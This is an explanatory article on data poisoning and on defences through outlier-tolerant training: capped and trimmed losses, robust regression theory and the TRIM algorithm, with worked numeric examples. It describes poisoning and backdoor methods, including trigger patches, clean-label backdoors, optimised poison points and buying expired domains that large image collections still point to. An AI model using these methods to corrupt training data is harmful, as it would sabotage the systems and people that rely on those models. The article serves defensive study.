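# Training that tolerates outliers as a defence against data poisoning, and its relation to robustness against adversarial examples

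## What data poisoning is, and how one bad example moves a model

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model misbehaves. Many systems learn from material that strangers supply, such as reported spam, malware samples from public repositories and images from the open web, and few organisations can check every item. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Two years later, researchers attacked spam filters with spam emails that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. After training on these emails, the filters blocked more legitimate messages.

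Defenders can inspect the data before training and remove whatever looks suspicious. They can also change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, so that the model incurs only a limited penalty for fitting a few examples badly. Such an objective is called outlier-tolerant, where an outlier is a training example that does not fit the pattern in the rest of the data. A poisoned example is often an outlier but need not be, and this largely determines what these defences can and cannot do.

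### Training as the minimisation of average loss

In supervised learning every training example pairs an input x with a label y, the correct answer for that input. A model f contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and turns an input into a prediction. A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

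(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every example has the same weight in this average, whether it came from an honest source or an attacker. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) starts from the observation that most learning algorithms assume their training data come from a natural or well-behaved distribution, while an attacker's data need not meet that assumption.

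When the label is a number, the usual choice is the squared loss, (y − f(x))². The difference y − f(x) is the residual. When the label is one of two classes, it is convenient to write them as +1 and −1 and to let f(x) be a score whose sign is the predicted class. The margin is then the label times the score, t = y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how far the score lies from zero. Four common losses depend on the margin alone:

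- The 0-1 loss is 1 if the margin is negative and 0 otherwise, so its average is simply the error rate.
- The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − t). It is the loss of the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a gap as possible.
- The squared loss becomes (1 − t)², because y² is always 1.
- The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−t)).

| Margin t | 0-1 | Hinge | Squared | Logistic |
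|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| −10 | 1 | 11 | 121 | 10.00 |

The 0-1 loss counts mistakes, which is what most users care about, but it is very hard to minimise. It jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Support Vector Machine Classifier via L0/1 Soft-Margin Loss*, study a stricter version that counts every example with a margin below 1. They note that minimising it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Practitioners therefore use the other three losses as substitutes. All three are convex, or bowl-shaped, so for a linear model a method that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point.

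The price appears in the bottom row of the table. An example with margin −10 counts as one mistake under the 0-1 loss, but it costs 11 under the hinge loss and 121 under the squared loss. As Wang and colleagues observe, convexity often makes a loss unbounded, and that weakens its robustness to outliers. (Losses with a ceiling avoid this, but give up convexity.)

### What an attacker can change

The simplest measure of an attacker's power is the poison rate ε, which *NT-ML* (2025) defines as the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples. Even a small rate can mean many examples. According to *SAGE* (2026), an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of image collections such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that the collections still pointed to. In a set of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images.

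Attacks also differ in how the poison gets in. An attacker who can only contribute new data leaves the honest examples in place, but theorists often assume a more powerful attacker. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) uses a contamination model in which the attacker sees all n clean examples and then replaces up to εn of them with anything. This is strictly stronger than the older model of the statistician Peter Huber, in which each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a bad one with probability ε. In Huber's model, the number of bad examples is random. An attacker who replaces examples can choose to delete the most informative honest ones, so a guarantee against replacement is stronger.

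Attacks also differ in which part of an example they change. In label flipping, the attacker gives some inputs the wrong label but leaves the inputs unaltered. This takes no knowledge of the model, though NIST warns that the attacker may need to mislabel a large share of the data to do general damage. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters inputs whose labels remain correct. That restriction is realistic when someone else does the labelling. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it.

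Clean-label poison is also harder to spot. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech", a contradiction that a person checking the data would notice. If the attacker starts from a harmless tweet instead, the label matches the text.

Their paper concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that the attacker plants during training and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, from 2017, the attackers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The model learned to associate the patch with that class, and afterwards put any image with the patch into it. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues,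 2025) notes that most backdoor attacks change both inputs and labels in this way. Clean-label backdoors, which leave the labels unchanged, typically need more poisoned examples.

Poisoning attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack, or availability attack, lowers overall accuracy until the model is useless. A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs, such as one malicious file that the attacker wants classified as harmless, and a backdoor attack changes it on inputs with the trigger. NIST points out that operators can usually detect an availability attack because ordinary performance figures drop. A targeted or backdoor attack can leave those figures almost unchanged, so preserving average accuracy does not show that a defence has stopped either.

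### Poisoned examples and adversarial examples

A poisoned example changes a model's parameters during training, and through them possibly every prediction the model makes. Poisoning is easy to confuse with adversarial examples, a better-known attack that comes after training. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a fixed model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the input is an image, and the classifier labels it as a different object even though the alteration is too small for a person to see. The model's parameters and its predictions on all other inputs stay the same.

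Data poisoning and adversarial examples call for different defences. The leading defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst small change of each input, whereas an outlier-tolerant objective allows the model to fit some training examples poorly. Backdoors combine elements of both attacks, since the attacker poisons the training data and must later place the trigger in an input. NIST describes them as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both.

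### Five points and a line

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the mechanism. Let the prediction be f(x) = w·x, a straight line through the origin with slope w, and let the clean training set be (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The slope with the smallest total squared loss has a simple formula, which Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, gives as

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

For the clean data, both sums are 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, so the slope is 1 and the line passes through all four points.

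Now an attacker adds the example (10,0), which makes the poison rate one in five. The numerator stays at 30, since 10 × 0 = 0, and the denominator grows by 100. The new slope is 30/130 = 0.231. At x = 4 the prediction falls from 4 to 0.92. The line now misses all five points, including the poisoned one, where it predicts 2.31 instead of 0.

The reason lies in the condition for a minimum. The derivative of (y − wx)² with respect to w is −2x(y − wx), so at the best slope the products of residual and input must add up to zero. Each example in effect pulls on the slope with a force equal to its residual times its input. A positive product pulls the slope up and a negative one pulls it down. At slope 1 the four clean examples have no residual and exert no pull, while the poison has a residual of −10 and pulls with −10 × 10 = −100. As the slope falls, the pull of the poison weakens and that of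 the clean points grows, until the two sides balance:

| Example | Residual at slope 0.231 | Residual × input | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| (2,2) | 1.54 | 3.08 | 0.03 |
| (3,3) | 2.31 | 6.92 | 0.07 |
| (4,4) | 3.08 | 12.31 | 0.12 |
| (10,0) | −2.31 | −23.08 | 0.77 |

The point (10,0) lowers the slope so much because its input is far from the other inputs. The point (1,−9) also lies 10 below the clean line, but its pull at slope 1 is only −10, and adding it instead of (10,0) would have lowered the slope only to 21/31, or about 0.677.

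Statisticians call this power leverage. For a line through the origin, an example's leverage is its squared input divided by the sum of all squared inputs, which is 100/130 = 0.77 for the poison. If the label of (10,0) rises by 1, the fitted line at x = 10 rises by 0.77, so the fit there depends mostly on that one label. Leverage always lies between 0 and 1, and Ding shows that its average equals the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, which is 0.2 here. With several inputs per example, the formula becomes xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, where the rows of the matrix X are the inputs of all the examples.

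The formula for leverage doesn't use labels, so leverage measures only how much harm an example could do. The point (10,10) has the same leverage as (10,0), but adding it instead would leave the slope at exactly 1. Clean examples with high leverage are valuable because they determine the line more precisely than points near the origin do. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists high leverage and a large residual among the reasons a fit changes when an example is deleted, and the poison here has both. Deleting it raises the slope by 0.77, while deleting (4,4), the most influential clean point, lowers the slope by 0.11.

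An attacker who can also choose the label can produce any slope. With the input still at 10, a slope of s requires the label 13s − 3, so the attacker can reverse the line to a slope of −1 by submitting (10, −16). With more clean data, the attacker would need a more extreme label or input, but the attack would still be possible.

Replacing the squared loss with the hinge loss stops a large residual from increasing an example's effect on the parameters, but an extreme input still increases it. For a classifier whose score is linear in the input, an example with margin below 1 contributes a gradient whose size is proportional to the size of its input, however wrong the prediction is.

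Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 handwritten digits to tell two numerals apart, such as 7 from 1. They then took a digit from one class, gave it the label of the other, and adjusted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the loss on a separate set of 500 digits. In the runs they display, adding this single image to the training set raised the classification error from between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20%. Flipping the label alone raised the error much less, so most of the increase came from adjusting the pixels.

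The figure somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness. A later account of the same experiment, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), explains that the single point was the best of five attempts from different starting images. Without restarts, the attacker needed to control at least 4 to 6% of the training data to reach the same error. The attacker also knew the learning algorithm and the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues call this generally unrealistic and present the result as a worst case.

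### One example too many, and no way to know which

In the five-point data after the attack, a slope of 1 still fits four examples perfectly and misses the fifth by 10, for a total squared loss of 100. A slope of 0.231 misses all five, but by less, and its total squared loss is only 23.1, so least squares chooses it. A training procedure that limited the penalty for getting one example wrong would have kept slope 1, and the attack would have had no effect. This is the central idea of outlier-tolerant training, whether the objective caps an example's loss, drops the example or gives it less weight.

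The difficulty is deciding which example to discard when the poisoned one is unknown. After the least-squares fit, the honest point (4,4) has the largest residual, 3.08, so the obvious rule of discarding the example with the largest residual removes the wrong point. The poisoned point has pulled the line towards itself, and its residual is now no larger than that of (3,3). Fitting again without (4,4) gives a slope of 0.123, further from the true slope than before.

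Deleting each example in turn and measuring how far the slope moves exposes the poison here only because there is one poisoned example. With two copies of (10,0) in the data, the slope is 0.130. Removing one copy shifts it by 0.10, not much more than the 0.07 from removing (4,4), because the remaining copy still pulls the line down. Testing the removal of every possible set of examples would solve this, but it soon becomes impractical because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 examples from 100.

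Even unlimited computation could not settle whether (10,0) is poison. If x is the dose of a drug and y its benefit, the point might be a forgery, or it might be the only honest record of what happens at a high dose. The five pairs of numbers are the same in both cases. Preferring slope 1 means assuming that most of the data are clean and that the clean examples share a pattern which the poison breaks. The point (10,0) does break the pattern, but a clean-label attacker submits examples that seem to belong with the clean ones.

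## Losses that stop growing when an example is badly wrong

Limiting the penalty for a large miss can protect the five-point fit, but the form of the limit matters. One of the best-known robust losses gives a worse fit than least squares.

### Influence as the slope of a loss

For a line through the origin, an example's pull on w is proportional to the slope of its loss at the current residual r, multiplied by its input x. The squared loss r² has slope 2r, which gives the earlier rule of residual times input, apart from the common factor 2. The size of the loss does not affect the pull. An example whose loss is enormous but flat exerts no pull, because a small change in w cannot reduce that loss. Statisticians call an example's pull its influence.

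For regression, Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. The Huber loss equals r², where r is the residual, until |r| reaches a threshold δ, and then grows linearly as 2δ|r| − δ². (Huber's own version is half of this, which has its minimum in the same place.) The truncated squared loss, min(r², c²), is flat once |r| exceeds c. In classification, the hinge loss grows linearly, and the ramp loss caps it. Collobert, Sinz and colleagues write the ramp loss as min(1 − s, max(0, 1 − t)), where t is the margin and s is a setting between −1 and 0. The cap is 1 − s, which equals 1 when s = 0.

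The table shows each loss at a large error, meaning a residual of size 10 for the first three losses and a margin of −10 for the last two.

| Loss | Formula | Value | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | r² | 100 | 20 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | r², then a line of slope 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Truncated squared, c = 1 | min(r², 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 11 | 1 |
| Ramp, s = 0 | min(1, max(0, 1 − t)) | 1 | 0 |

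The influence of a residual grows without limit under the squared loss, levels off under the Huber and hinge losses, and falls back to zero under the truncated and ramp losses. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) describes the benefit of the ramp loss as preventing a noisy example from influencing the solution more than any other misclassified point.

### Three losses on the five points

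Under the Huber loss with threshold 1, every residual counts as at most 1 when it pulls on the slope. At slope 1, this reduces the pull of the poisoned point (10,0) from −100 to −10. But the cap also limits the pulls of the clean points to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their total stays just below 10 while the slope is positive, because the residual of (1,1) is then less than 1. The poisoned point therefore pulls harder than the clean points until the slope drops below 0.1, where its own residual is less than 1 and its pull starts to weaken. The pulls balance when 10 − w = 100w, which gives w = 10/101, or about 0.099, compared with 0.231 under least squares.

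The Huber loss fails here because it limits the influence of a large residual but not of an extreme input, so the false example keeps its leverage. An attacker can bring the slope within 0.00001 of any chosen value s by submitting the point (1000, 1000s). The Huber loss works very well when the false example has an ordinary input. Adding (1,−9) to the clean data instead of (10,0) lowers the least-squares slope to 0.677 but the Huber slope only to 0.967, and the Huber slope would be the same if the label were −9 million.

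The truncated squared loss with c = 1 does recover the clean line. At slope 1 the honest points cost nothing and the poison costs 1, and no other slope has a total that low:

| Slope | Squared total | Huber total | Truncated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 19 | **1** |
| 0.231 | **23.08** | 15.05 | 4.59 |
| 0.099 | 25.33 | **15.01** | 4.79 |
| 0.010 | 29.42 | 15.81 | 3.99 |

The best slope stays at 1 even with three copies of (10,0) in the data, because slope 1 then has a loss of 3 and the best line through the poisoned points has a loss of just under 4. The best slope changes only when a fourth copy is added, which makes half of the data poisoned.

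The last row of the table shows a false local minimum. At a slope of 1/101, about 0.01, the truncated total is 3.99, and a small change in either direction increases it. The line there almost passes through the poison, the loss on (1,1) is just under the cap, and the losses on the other three honest points have reached it. A search that starts at slope 0.05 ends at this minimum. At slopes below −0.1 or above 2, all five examples have reached the cap, so the total is exactly 5 and there is no downhill direction.

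### Why a bounded loss cannot be convex

Any cap on the loss brings these traps, because a bounded loss cannot be convex unless it is constant, and a model cannot learn from a constant loss. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines. If the loss has a nonzero slope anywhere, the tangent there rises without limit in one direction, and the loss must rise with it.

Convexity also prevents influence from falling as an error grows, because the slope of a convex curve never decreases from left to right. The best a convex loss can do with a gross error is therefore to cap the slope, as the Huber and hinge losses do. A capped slope limits the damage if the inputs are limited in size, but otherwise one point can still control the fit. Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans (2012) noted in *A Polynomial-time Form of Robust Regression* that existing formulations were either NP-hard or allowed an unbounded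 response to a single leverage point. Their estimator approximates the hard problem in polynomial time and keeps some robustness guarantees.

### Searching for the right minimum

An integer program can solve the non-convex problem exactly. It gives each example a yes-or-no variable that records whether its loss has reached the cap, and a solver searches the combinations systematically. *Tightening big Ms in integer programming formulations for support vector machines* (2024) speeds up this search for the ramp loss, but describes solving large data sets exactly as an ongoing problem. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) notes that the ramp-loss problem has no well-established dual, the reformulation that many solvers use for the ordinary SVM.

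A cheaper method uses the fact that the ramp loss is a difference of two convex functions. With u = 1 − t,

min(max(u, 0), 1) = max(u, 0) − max(u − 1, 0)

The first term is the hinge loss, and the second removes the part above the cap. The procedure replaces the second term with its tangent at the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. In each round, examples that the current solution misclassifies have no effect on the new one unless their margin rises above 1. The total loss never increases, but the method finds only a local minimum, as *Ramp Loss Linear Programming Support Vector Machine* notes.

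Papers disagree about how much computation the procedure needs. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) lists it among the computationally demanding methods because every iteration processes the whole training set. *Trading Convexity for Scalability* (2006) had argued that the non-convex problem can be faster to solve than the convex one. An SVM's solution depends only on its support vectors, the examples that affect the boundary, and under the ramp loss the misclassified examples are no longer support vectors.

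Another approach, graduated non-convexity, starts with a cap on the loss so loose that the problem is nearly convex, then tightens it step by step, beginning each search from the previous solution. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as popular in robotics and computer vision but in need of careful tuning.

The five points show how lowering the cap in stages can go wrong. The search starts from the least-squares slope of 0.231. Capping the squared residual at 9 removes the influence of (4,4), and the slope falls to 0.123. Lowering the cap to 5 also removes the influence of (3,3), giving 0.048, and lowering it to 1 removes that of (2,2), leaving the search in the false minimum at 0.010. Imposing the cap of 1 immediately would have worked better. At slope 0.231 only (1,1) has a residual below 1, so it alone determines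 the next fit, and the slope rises to 1. This would be luck, because a high-leverage outlier can give the honest points such large residuals in the starting fit that the cap removes the influence of the points needed to correct it.

### Adaptive alternation

Talak and colleagues propose a general method that works with any non-negative loss, including those used to train neural networks. They pass the loss f of each example through a function σ, which they call a robust loss kernel. The slope of σ must be 1 at zero, never increase, and approach 0 for large losses. σ therefore leaves small losses almost unchanged and flattens large ones. Two examples, for a constant c, are the truncated kernel, min(f, c), and the Geman–McClure kernel, cf/(c + f), which levels off smoothly towards c. Several losses designed for training neural networks on mislabelled data also fit the definition.

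The method rests on a duality that Black and Rangarajan published in 1996. Minimising the sum of σ(fᵢ(w)) is equivalent to minimising

Σ [uᵢ × fᵢ(w) + Φ(uᵢ)]

over both the parameters w and a weight uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every example, where Φ is a charge for lowering the weight. For the truncated kernel the charge is c(1 − u). Keeping an example then costs f, dropping it costs c, and the cheaper option costs min(f, c), as it should. In the original version the weights multiplied squared losses. That suits residuals but makes little sense for cross-entropy, the usual loss of a neural classifier, so Talak and colleagues changed the duality to keep f unsquared.

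For fixed parameters, the best weight is the slope of the kernel, σ′(fᵢ). The truncated kernel gives weight 1 below c and 0 above it. The Geman–McClure kernel gives 1/(1 + f/c)², so with c = 1 an example with loss 1 keeps a quarter of its weight and one with loss 100 keeps about 0.0001. For fixed weights, what remains is ordinary weighted training. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Every few rounds, adjust c until the average weight equals ζ, the expected share of clean examples.
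2. Compute the weight of each example from its current loss.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run T steps of an ordinary optimiser on the weighted loss.

The first step removes the need to tune c, but the defender must now guess ζ, which is 1 − ε when the only outliers are poison. With the truncated kernel, the method amounts to training on the fraction ζ of the data that the model fits best. Even a correct guess does not fix the five-point fit. With ζ = 0.8 and a least-squares start, the algorithm drops (4,4) and gets stuck at slope 0.123, where (4,4) still has the largest residual.

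The convergence theorem for adaptive alternation covers outliers of any kind, with no assumption about their distribution. It guarantees that training gets close to the best loss attainable on outlier-free data if the parameters stay in a region where the outliers' distortions of the gradient, each multiplied by its weight and squared, average less than a fixed bound. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates a model from a few examples at a time, needs the same condition without the weights. Since no weight exceeds 1, the region for adaptive alternation is larger.

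The theorem does not show that training stays inside the region. A poisoned example that the current model fits well keeps a weight near 1, so the method gives no protection against it. The proof also assumes well-behaved clean losses, outlier distortions at least as large as the clean gradients, and clean examples whose gradients never oppose the clean average. Talak and colleagues found it hard to relate convergence to the share of outliers, so they give no breakdown point.

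They tested the method with outlier shares from 0 to 90%. In linear regression on 1,000 examples, they added random errors to some labels and trained on one example at a time. SGD failed to converge, while both adaptive versions did better. Gradient descent on the full data set also found the outlier-free solution without any protection, because the errors averaged out to zero. The test therefore measures how well the method steadies updates more than how well it resists misleading data.

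When labels were replaced at random in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, all three adaptive versions beat SGD. The clearest result came from Nerfacto, a system that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. With 80% of the training pixels corrupted, the ordinary optimiser recovered no reasonable image, while the truncated kernel still produced good views. The outliers in all three experiments were random, whereas an attacker would choose outliers that agree with one another, as copies of (10,0) do.

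### Random label noise against convex losses

Given these difficulties, a defender might prefer to keep a convex loss and accept less robustness. Two theorems by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio show how much robustness this can sacrifice. Their 2010 paper, *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, considers noise without an attacker, where each label flips independently with some probability η between 0 and ½. The theorem covers every loss that is convex and smooth, never rises with the margin, has a negative slope at margin 0 and tends to zero for large margins. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the exponential loss of the AdaBoost algorithm and the logistic loss among them. The definition excludes the squared loss, which rises again beyond margin 1, and, strictly, the hinge loss, which has a kink.

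For any such loss and any noise rate, Long and Servedio construct four examples with two inputs each, all with label +1:

- one "large-margin" example at (1, 0)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)
- two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ)

The number γ is small and depends on the loss and the noise rate. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first input gets all four examples right. But after the random flips, the linear classifier with the smallest average loss misclassifies both penalizers, so its accuracy is 50%.

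The logistic loss with 10% noise and γ = 0.05 shows why. Classifying the penalizers with confidence requires a large weight on the first input, but a large weight gives each flipped copy of the large-margin example a very high loss. Minimizing the average loss therefore keeps the first weight down to about 2.92, while the puller, whose second input is five times as large as a penalizer's, drives the second weight up to about 3.54. A penalizer's score is then 0.05 × (2.92 − 3.54), or about −0.03, which has the wrong sign. The ramp loss avoids this problem because, with weights (20, 0), every correctly labelled copy has a loss of 0 and every flipped copy has a loss of 1, and no classifier can have a lower average loss.

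Neither early stopping nor a fixed limit on the size of the weights helps. Long and Servedio also tried a larger version, with 4,000 examples, 21 two-valued features and 10% label noise. Over 100 data sets, three boosting algorithms with convex losses had average training errors of 27 to 33%, although a simple majority vote of the features fits all the original labels. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) traced the logistic version's failure to the slope of the loss, which is steep at the mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers, while each penalizer has only a small weight. When *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) tested non-convex alternatives on this problem, also at 10% noise, errors on clean labels ranged from 9.8% for the best method to 28.2% for the worst.

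The theorem depends on the classifier being linear, as Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) showed in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, although many later papers cited it as proof that noise defeats convex losses in general. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers trained with a convex loss learn the same noisy data correctly at any noise rate below ½. These models can set their confidence separately for each point, whereas a linear model cannot lower its confidence on the large-margin example without also lowering it elsewhere. The paper's analysis assumes random noise and training on the whole domain, and it does not address performance on new inputs. Flexibility is less clearly an advantage against an attacker, since a flexible model can also adapt to each poisoned point.

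### Malicious noise and the role of leverage

The second theorem is closer to data poisoning. In *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, Long and Servedio give an all-knowing adversary probability ε of replacing each example with any input of length at most 1 and any label. A linear boundary classifies all the clean data correctly, and every clean example lies at least a distance γ, called the margin, from that boundary. The learner must reach an error of at most τ on clean data.

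By the theorem, no method that minimises a convex substitute for the error rate can guarantee a target error τ on data with margin γ once the poisoning rate ε reaches 16τγ, for τ and γ up to ⅛. Adding a standard penalty on large weights does not change this. If the target error is 1% and the margin is 0.01, poisoning 0.16% of the data is enough to rule out the guarantee. Without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can withstand a poisoning rate above τ/(1 + τ), which is about 1% here. The limit for convex losses is therefore lower than the limit for all algorithms only when the margin is below about 1/16.

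The proof uses leverage, meaning that examples with larger inputs pull harder on a weight. Nearly all clean examples sit at (0, 1) and a share 2τ sits very close to (γ, 0), all with label +1. Half of the adversary's examples are at (1, 0) with label −1. The other half, at (0, 1) with label −1, ensure that a minimum exists. Only the examples on the first axis affect the first weight. When that weight is zero, they all have margin 0, so the loss has the same slope for each of them, whichever convex loss the learner chose. Each group's pull then depends only on how many examples it has and how large their inputs are. The rare clean examples pull the weight up with 2τ × γ, and the poison pulls it down with 8τγ × 1. The downward pull is larger, so the first weight becomes negative and the classifier gets all the rare examples wrong, for an error of 2τ.

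A capped loss would reverse this outcome. Leaving the poison at (1, 0) unfitted adds about 8τγ to the loss, while leaving the rare clean examples unfitted adds 2τ, which is more whenever γ is below ¼.

Neither theorem follows from the other. The first fixes the noise rate and then builds a data set whose margin depends on it, while the second fixes the margin and limits how much noise a learner can tolerate. The second limit is tight, because older algorithms for linear classifiers, such as the perceptron, tolerate poison rates of order τγ. Long and Servedio's non-convex algorithm exceeds that by a factor of order √log(1/γ), an improvement they call "not large". It combines random linear classifiers by majority vote and does not minimise a ramp loss, so it provides no guarantee for the capped losses that practitioners use.

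The barrier also depends on worst-case clean data, in which a few decisive examples lie almost alone near the boundary. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) reviews a result for clean data that have a wide enough margin and come from a mixture of well-behaved, bell-like distributions. An ordinary SVM with the convex hinge loss then tolerates a poison rate of order γ, however small the target error. Shen also removes the dependence on γ by reweighting the examples.

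## Dropping the worst-fitted examples during training

A capped loss lets training give up on an example once its error passes a threshold, and the defender has to choose that threshold. A trimmed loss uses a quota instead. The defender decides to keep h of the n training examples, and training searches for the model and the retained subset S that together give the smallest total:

minimise Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the examples i in S, where S holds exactly h examples

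For any given model, the best subset is the h examples with the smallest losses. A model's trimmed loss is therefore the sum of its h smallest losses, so it measures each model only on the examples that model fits best.

In the five-point data, with (1,1) to (4,4) clean and (10,0) poisoned, the right quota is four. Each row below drops one example and fits the other four by least squares:

| Dropped example | Slope | Total squared loss on the other four |
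|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | 1 | **0** |
| (4,4) | 0.123 | 12.28 |
| (3,3) | 0.174 | 17.36 |
| (2,2) | 0.206 | 20.63 |
| (1,1) | 0.225 | 22.48 |

The clean subset has the smallest loss, so a procedure that tried all five subsets would recover the true slope exactly.

A quota on dropped examples is closely related to a cap on each example's loss. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (Meng, Gómez and Mazumder, 2026) studies a version in which the defender may drop any number of examples but incurs a fixed penalty for each, which is equivalent to using the truncated squared loss. The defender needs to know how large an honest error can be to set the penalty, and the poison rate to set a quota.

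### Tolerating bad data up to one half

With squared errors, the method is called least trimmed squares, and it comes from the statistician Peter Rousseeuw. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, observed that most attempts at robust regression had replaced the square with another function but kept the sum. Two of the best known, least absolute errors and Huber's method, had a breakdown point of zero, because a single example with an extreme enough input could move the fit any distance. Rousseeuw's main proposal was to replace the sum with the median and minimise the median of the squared residuals. Least trimmed squares was a variant that minimises the sum of roughly the smaller half of them.

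Both methods have a breakdown point of one half, meaning that their error stays finite as long as the poison rate is below 50%. For least trimmed squares, if at least h examples are clean, a model near the clean fit has a modest trimmed loss, because the loss can be computed on h clean examples. A model that the attacker has moved far from the clean fit matches the poison and perhaps a few clean examples that happen to lie on its line. If these examples together number fewer than h, the model's trimmed loss must also include clean examples with enormous errors, which makes it higher than the loss of the model near the clean fit.

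Rousseeuw and van Driessen give the breakdown point as (n − h)/n, where h is the number of examples kept out of n, so a defender who keeps 80% of the data can tolerate 20% poison. Keeping less than half would not help, since the poison could then fill the retained subset by itself. In general, no other method can tolerate a majority of bad data either, because it cannot tell from the data alone which part is good.

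In one simulation, Rousseeuw scattered 30 good points around the line y = x + 2 and added a cluster of 20 bad ones around (7,2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's method gave almost the same line. Minimising the median squared residual gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09. Good points had the largest residuals after least squares, as (4,4) does in the five-point data.

On clean data, however, the error of least median of squares shrinks only with the cube root of the number of examples, whereas the errors of least trimmed squares and ordinary least squares shrink with the square root. A high breakdown point also guarantees only that the error stays finite, and a finite error can still be large. Rousseeuw regarded a high breakdown point as necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

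### Why the best subset is hard to find

All of these guarantees are for the best subset. As Meng and colleagues point out, a subset that is only good may not have any of them, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

Price, Silwal and Zhou (2022), in *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization*, show that it is also NP-hard to approximate the smallest trimmed loss to within any factor, even if the algorithm may drop several times as many examples as the quota allows. Their argument treats each example as a linear equation that the parameters should satisfy. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which almost all the equations can hold at once from one in which only a small share can. In the first kind of system, dropping the few equations that fail leaves a loss of exactly zero. In the second, some equation still fails even after many more are dropped,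 so the loss is positive. An algorithm that guaranteed a loss within some factor of the smallest would therefore return zero only for the first kind of system, which would distinguish the two.

The result concerns worst-case data and models with many parameters. When the number of parameters p is small and fixed, the problem is manageable in principle, because the model can split n examples into kept and dropped ones in only about n^p ways. Meng and colleagues used this fact in a solver for the penalty version. Earlier exact methods could handle roughly 100 examples with 10 input features. On synthetic data with 5,000 examples and 20 features, the new solver took one minute to find a fit and prove that its loss was within 1% of the optimum, which no competing method managed in an hour. Data sets in research on poisoned regression often have more than 100 features, so defenders have mostly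 used faster procedures that don't provide such a proof.

### TRIM, one round at a time

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, brought trimming to data poisoning with an algorithm called TRIM. It trains linear regression models, with or without a penalty on large weights. The defender tells it how many examples are poisoned, so h equals the number of clean ones. TRIM then proceeds as follows:

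1. Pick h examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every training example, including those outside the current subset.
3. Keep the h examples with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model to these examples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss on the retained examples stops falling.

An example that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next. The procedure always ends, because neither choosing the best-fitted examples nor refitting the model can raise the loss, and the number of possible subsets is finite. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, it took at most a few dozen rounds.

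TRIM can still end on the wrong subset. When it starts from the least-squares fit to all five points, it fails in the same way as adaptive alternation, dropping the clean point (4,4) and getting stuck at slope 0.123. Its loss there is 12.28, although the right subset has a loss of 0.

A random start is not much better. There are five ways to pick four of the five points, and four of them include the poisoned point (10,0). From each of those four, TRIM ends at slope 0.123. It finds the true line only if the random choice leaves out (10,0).

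The attack works because the poisoned input is so extreme. If the false example is (x,0) instead, and TRIM again starts from the least-squares fit to all the data, the poison has the largest residual whenever x is between 0 and 7.5. TRIM then discards it in the first round and recovers slope 1. Beyond 7.5, the poison pulls the fitted line so far towards itself that (4,4) has the largest residual.

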